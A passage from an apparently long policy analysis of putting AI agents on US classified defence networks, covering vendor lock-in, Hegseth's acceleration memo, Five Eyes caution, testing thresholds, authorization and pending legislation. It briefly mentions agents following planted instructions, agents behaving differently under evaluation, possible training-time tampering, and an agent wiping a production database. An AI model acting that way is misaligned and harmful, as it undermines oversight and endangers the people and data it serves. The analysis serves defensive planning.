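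Michael had reason to make the move sound quick, and several of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may not have known everything. The accounts could also differ because no one had a complete list of where Claude was running. Either way, the department took about seven months to stop using a model that it reportedly used much like a chatbot. Replacing the model behind thousands of agents, each with its own tools and permissions, would probably take more retesting, because a model that summarises well may still choose tools badly.

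A model's work also remains in use after the model is removed. Circlo reports that Palantir built Maven with Claude Code. If Claude were removed, any faults in that code would remain, and the developers who maintain it would no longer have the tool used to write it.

Users also have to adjust when a model is replaced. Kahn told Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected users with the most customised workflows to be most at risk. An agency could reduce this risk by running both models on the same tasks for a few weeks and giving staff examples of the new model's errors, but it can't do this if it has to remove a supplier's product overnight.

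Vincent reports that Michael has called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. A second supplier protects the department only if its model has already passed security approval, staff have tested their important agents on it, and there is enough computing capacity. If three models share the work equally and one is withdrawn, each of the others has to handle 50 per cent more.

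An agency that uses more suppliers still depends on suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the government's two supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court still found a risk, partly because the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Every company that trains and maintains a model for the government has the same kind of influence. An agency can limit this influence by testing each update inside the closed network and refusing any it hasn't approved, but it can't easily detect something a supplier put into the model during training.

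### "Most of these agents are simple and hardly used"

GenAI.mil's fleet of agents is less powerful than its size suggests. Many of the agents are probably rarely used, and many seem able only to read and draft. For example, an agent that reformats a staff officer's meeting notes can't delete a server or pass orders to another agent, and the officer can correct any mistakes in the draft.

This reply removes most of the risk from interaction, at least for now, and much of the risk from serious actions.

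Keeping agents simple does less to reduce common-mode failure. Simple agents still rely on the same few models, and a few popular agents may account for most of the sessions. If an update caused summaries to drop the word "not" once in every thousand documents, the summaries would still look normal. At April's rate of about 25,000 sessions a day, with one document per session, the fault would reverse about 25 statements a day. Some would end up in briefings, where readers wouldn't know that the same fault had affected other documents.

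Unused agents can also hold files that their builders attached and forgot about. A list of names or a draft plan may remain available to everyone the builder shared the agent with. Deleting the original document wouldn't necessarily delete the agent's copy.

The simplicity may not last, either. One official has already complained that he can't connect GenAI.mil to his inbox, and many users would probably welcome that feature. If administrators added email access to the whole platform by default, hundreds of thousands of existing agents could gain the ability to send messages on the same day. Nobody would have reviewed them for that ability, and many of their builders would have moved to other jobs. Administrators should therefore add new abilities only to agents whose current owners request them. The department would need the same rule if it copied existing agents to SIPRNet, where they could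 read secret files while following unchanged instructions.

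## Whether agents should go onto classified networks now

The US government has given two different answers to this question. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to speed up its use of AI, including agents, and to offer leading models at all classification levels. In May, the National Security Agency, part of the same department, joined its Five Eyes partners in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

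### An order to hurry and advice to be careful

Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It doesn't define alignment. Hegseth may have meant how faithfully a model follows its developers' intentions, or how fully offices agree before they act.

Hegseth's orders require vendors to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. Offices should accept one another's authorizations to operate, and an office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Two of the seven leading projects are about agents, one for office work and the other for battle management "from campaign planning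 to kill chain execution". In a speech reported by Air University, he called barriers to data sharing, authorization and testing "operational risks" and said, "we are blowing up these barriers."

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They suggest organisations first consider whether they could drop a repetitive task. Until standards and tests mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

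Taken literally, "non-sensitive" rules out everything on SIPRNet and JWICS. According to TechInformed, the NSA presented the advice as focusing on critical infrastructure and the defence sector, so it is not meant only for businesses. The agencies have also kept the limit, which still appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September.

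But the agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy gradually increase. That would make little sense if agents had to stay on low-risk tasks permanently, and TechInformed reads the low-risk advice as a starting point. The guidance doesn't specify what evidence would justify letting an agent handle secrets. It also isn't binding, whereas Hegseth's memorandum is an order to his department.

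### The case for deployment

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that adversaries will use agents, that staff have more work than they can handle, that classified networks are better controlled than the internet, and that delay drives people to unapproved tools.

Adversaries already use agents to attack networks, as the ARTEX break-ins showed. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred adopting an imperfect strategy now to waiting for a perfect one. Its opponents agreed that development should be fast, but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would improve security or lead to escalation.

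The attacks are a good reason to use agents that help defend networks, where minutes matter, but a much weaker reason to let a planning agent read the files on an upcoming raid. Agents might help a rival's staff work faster, but there is no public evidence of how much any military has gained from using them on its own secret networks. A rival that deploys badly secured agents also gives American intelligence a new way into its networks.

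The staff shortage is easier to document. Mark Gorak, a senior official quoted in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026), put it at 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The Air Force's paper backlog of 140 million pages would take about 2,600 people a full year to read at two minutes a page. No agency will hire that many readers, so the realistic choice is to use software or leave most of the pages unread.

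Agents also create work, though, because someone has to set their permissions, test updates and investigate alarms. Many of those jobs require the cyber specialists the department lacks. An agent that saves a supply office ten hours and takes up one hour of a security team's time saves time overall, but it adds work for the team that is already short of staff.

Classified networks are better protected against outsiders, because users have clearances, agencies monitor them, and an attacker abroad can't connect directly. But a closed network may lack protections that the vendor runs on its public service, such as OpenAI's monitors. The vendor also doesn't receive the transcripts, so on JWICS the agency would have to review them itself. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered some break-ins by their agents only by rereading old transcripts.

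The best evidence for the claim about unapproved tools is an official's statement to Vincent in September that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude account, what took him four hours on government systems. If his estimate is right, the time saved is a strong temptation to use unapproved tools, though he didn't say that he took government work home. The alleged connection of Claude Code to an intelligence environment on NIPRNet would be a more direct example, but Accenture disputes it.

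Both cases concern unclassified systems. Staff on SIPRNet can't connect a personal account, because the network has no route to the vendor. To use one, they would have to copy secrets onto an outside computer. That is a serious crime, and far fewer people would risk it to save a few hours of work. The temptation is therefore mainly a reason to improve the tools on NIPRNet, where the department already allows agents.

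### The case for waiting

Those who favor waiting argue that prompt injection is unsolved, standards are immature, mistakes with secrets can't be undone, and human review can't keep up.

OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so an agency that waits for a complete fix may wait forever. The decision is better based on how much damage an agent could do after an attack succeeds. If the worst result would be a wrong paragraph in a draft that an analyst will check, the agency may reasonably accept the risk. But if the agent could release a compartmented report to an ally, a slightly more resistant model won't make the risk acceptable.

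Immature standards are a better reason for delay, because the problem may be temporary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current security tests, and that the tests only partly capture real conditions. They conclude that gaps in testing can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. An official who approves an agent today therefore can't be sure what its test scores mean.

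Supporters of deployment can reply that nobody writes good standards without experience. Much of that experience can come from GenAI.mil, where a mistake exposes no classified information. An unclassified platform can't show how well software keeps two compartments apart, but an agency could test that with made-up secrets.

Whether an agent's mistake can be undone depends on the mistake. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped the production database of a startup, PocketOS, in nine seconds. Such a loss could be repaired from a separate backup that the agent can't reach, but a secret that reaches a foreign government can't be recalled. The damage is usually smaller if a cleared colleague sees a file from the wrong compartment, because security officers can delete her copy and remind her of her obligations, though she can't forget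 what she read.

A commander may also act on an agent's error before anyone finds it, and restoring a backup cannot undo an airstrike. AI researchers cited in iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* warned that made-up information in classified settings could have deadly consequences.

Human review can keep up with a limited number of agents. The earlier estimate was that one full-time reviewer could investigate the alarms afterwards on a platform with 25,000 sessions a day. Approving actions beforehand takes more people. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on approvals, at five minutes per action, can consider 720 actions a day. A command could limit its agents to that many consequential actions a day instead of banning the agents or letting approvals become a formality.

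### Four ways to go part of the way

An agency can also deploy agents with limits on what they read, what they change or how quickly they gain authority.

| Limit | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agents | Any task that ends in a message or a changed record | False summaries, and answers that reveal too much |
| One compartment at a time | Connections between compartments | Errors and leaks within the compartment |
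| Authority earned by test results | Speed, especially after a model update | Behaviour that the tests didn't reveal |
| Reversible actions only | Sending, publishing and permanent deletion | Changes that nobody notices in time |

Read-only agents can provide most of the help that agents offer with the reading backlog. They can't overwrite a neighbouring command's ammunition records, even if a captured letter contains instructions to do so. They must also open only files that their users may read, or users could get around need-to-know through them. Even then, a disloyal user can have an agent condense a thousand reports, as described earlier. Read-only access would also disappoint people like the official who wanted AI inside his inbox, since much of the time he hoped to save was probably in carrying out tasks.

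Confining each agent to one compartment would keep a mistake in that compartment from exposing the others, but an analyst would still have to connect the shipyard report with the intercepted radio traffic herself. Each compartment would also need its own index, logs and reviewers, which would add work for a security staff that is already short of people.

A rule that lets agents take only reversible actions depends on how long those actions stay reversible. If an agent changes the coordinates in a target record, an officer can restore the old ones in seconds, but only until a pilot uses the new ones. Changes to such records would need a waiting period, or a person's approval, before anyone could act on them. The rule also doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can reverse a disclosure.

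Staged authority is closest to the approach Army Cyber Command describes, in which agents start in a sandbox and gain freedom as they improve. The command has published no thresholds, but a simple calculation indicates how much testing they might require. To be 95 per cent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than a fraction *p* of runs, a tester needs about 3/*p* consecutive runs without one, if the runs are independent and resemble real work.

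| What the agent may do next | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free runs needed | Time at 200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for a user | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| Change records with approval | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| Change records alone | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |

The thresholds are invented, but they illustrate a conflict with the strategy. If the agency installs a new model every 30 days and restarts the count each time, the agent never reaches the threshold for acting alone. Faster testing in a sandbox would help, though an agent may behave differently there.

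The agency could instead keep the old model for agents that have earned authority and start the new one with the least authority. This is compatible with Hegseth's order, which requires that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days, but he also objects to working with models that are "months or years old". A slower schedule would also give developers more time to discover what a model did in testing. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, so on the 30-day schedule a model could reach a secret network before its developer learned of a similar breach.

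### Who can say yes

The authorizing official for the network or system decides whether an agent platform may run, usually by following the Risk Management Framework. The system's owner first states what information the system will handle and how much harm losing that information would cause. The owner then chooses security controls from NIST's catalogue and puts them in place, and an assessor tests them. The official grants or refuses the authorization to operate, and staff monitor an authorized system for as long as it runs.

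Before that decision, a commercial model goes through security testing that involves DISA and the NSA, according to the former official mentioned earlier. Defense One describes "months of security testing" before the August launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. That testing was for a first approval on an unclassified platform rather than an update, but it suggests how ambitious a 30-day schedule is. Public accounts don't explain how the two agencies divide the work. They also don't specify what result would make a model fail, so outsiders can't tell whether shorter testing reflects better methods or lower standards.

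An ordinary authorization lasts for a fixed period, often three years, which suits software that seldom changes. Under continuous authorization, which the department set out in a 2022 memorandum, an official approves how a team builds and monitors software, so the team can release new versions without a new approval for each one. The team must constantly monitor its security controls, actively defend the system and protect its software supply chain.

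To handle model updates, this arrangement would need more than conventional monitoring, which looks for missing patches and altered settings. A new model can choose tools differently while every setting stays the same. The official would also need measures of an agent's behaviour, such as how often it attempts a forbidden action or follows a planted instruction in a weekly test. The approval should lapse automatically if those measures worsen, much as Shajari proposes.

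Hegseth's push for reciprocity could save months of repeated paperwork. Reciprocity is safest when the second office uses the same agent for the same purpose. If the Navy has approved an agent to draft travel forms, its tests give the Air Force little basis for deciding whether to let the same model change maintenance records.

The Barrier Removal Board's power has limits too. Need-to-know rests largely on an executive order, which a department cannot set aside even though it is not a statute. The board could waive the many testing and approval procedures that come from the department's own instructions. The department has not published a list of the board's waivers. It also chose performance measures that favour speed. A critic writing for Inkstick argues that the strategy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability. The memorandum also calls for measures of usage and "mission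 impact", but not of errors, leaks or security incidents.

### Laws, policies and audits as of November 2026

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Rapid deployment across the department | In force since January 2026 |
| Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" | Software development with AI | In force since 8 September 2026 |
| Defence authorization act for 2026 | Assessment of models, test environments, long-term AI policy | Law, with some deadlines still ahead |
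| House bill for 2027 | Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Passed by the House on 22 July |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | A department-wide system for deploying agents | Approved in committee on 12 June |
| S. 4656 | "Secure and accountable use" of AI by the department | Referred to committee on 2 June |
| NIST control overlays | Additions to its security catalogue, some for agents | In development in early 2026 |

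None of the measures in force sets specific conditions for putting an agent on SIPRNet or JWICS. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer signed the software guidance on 31 August. That guidance concerns how people build programs with AI, so it could affect a coding agent but wouldn't determine what an analyst's agent may read.

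The 2026 act comes closest to requiring a common test. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act directs the department to create a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. This framework is due by June 2027 and must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. That is 17 months after Hegseth ordered faster deployment, so many models may be in use before the test exists. The act also gave the department 180 days to write an AI security policy that addresses threats such as prompt injection. The policy was due in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

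The act also creates a steering committee on the future of AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the committee will study "agentic algorithms" as one of several technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any mental task). The committee could also study access control for today's agents, though that isn't its main purpose.

The House and Senate emphasise different things for 2027. The incident programme in the House bill would identify, track and fix problems with AI across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could supply the failure rates that both sides of this argument lack, if it counts near misses and agents' own misconduct as well as attacks. The version that a House committee approved in June also included a framework to speed up the security authorization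 of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The Senate committee's bill would set up a department-wide "ecosystem" for agents and make the services apply the Risk Management Framework the same way, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Common rules would make reciprocity safer, because an official would know what another office had tested.

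Neither bill is law. Senate Democrats blocked debate in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the text together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Congress faces a government shutdown deadline on 11 December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

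NIST proposed its overlays in August 2025, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. Like the rest of NIST's catalogue, they would not bind classified networks by themselves.

There appears to be no public audit of AI agents on classified networks. Older audits of the department's AI work found weaknesses that would matter for agents. In 2020 its inspector general found that offices and contractors had not consistently applied security controls to the data in their AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the department lacked a full plan for completing its AI inventory, and in 2023 that it had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. These findings predate GenAI.mil, so they don't show how well the department manages agents today. An auditor with the necessary clearances could check that by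 comparing what each agent in a SIPRNet sample can open with what its task requires.
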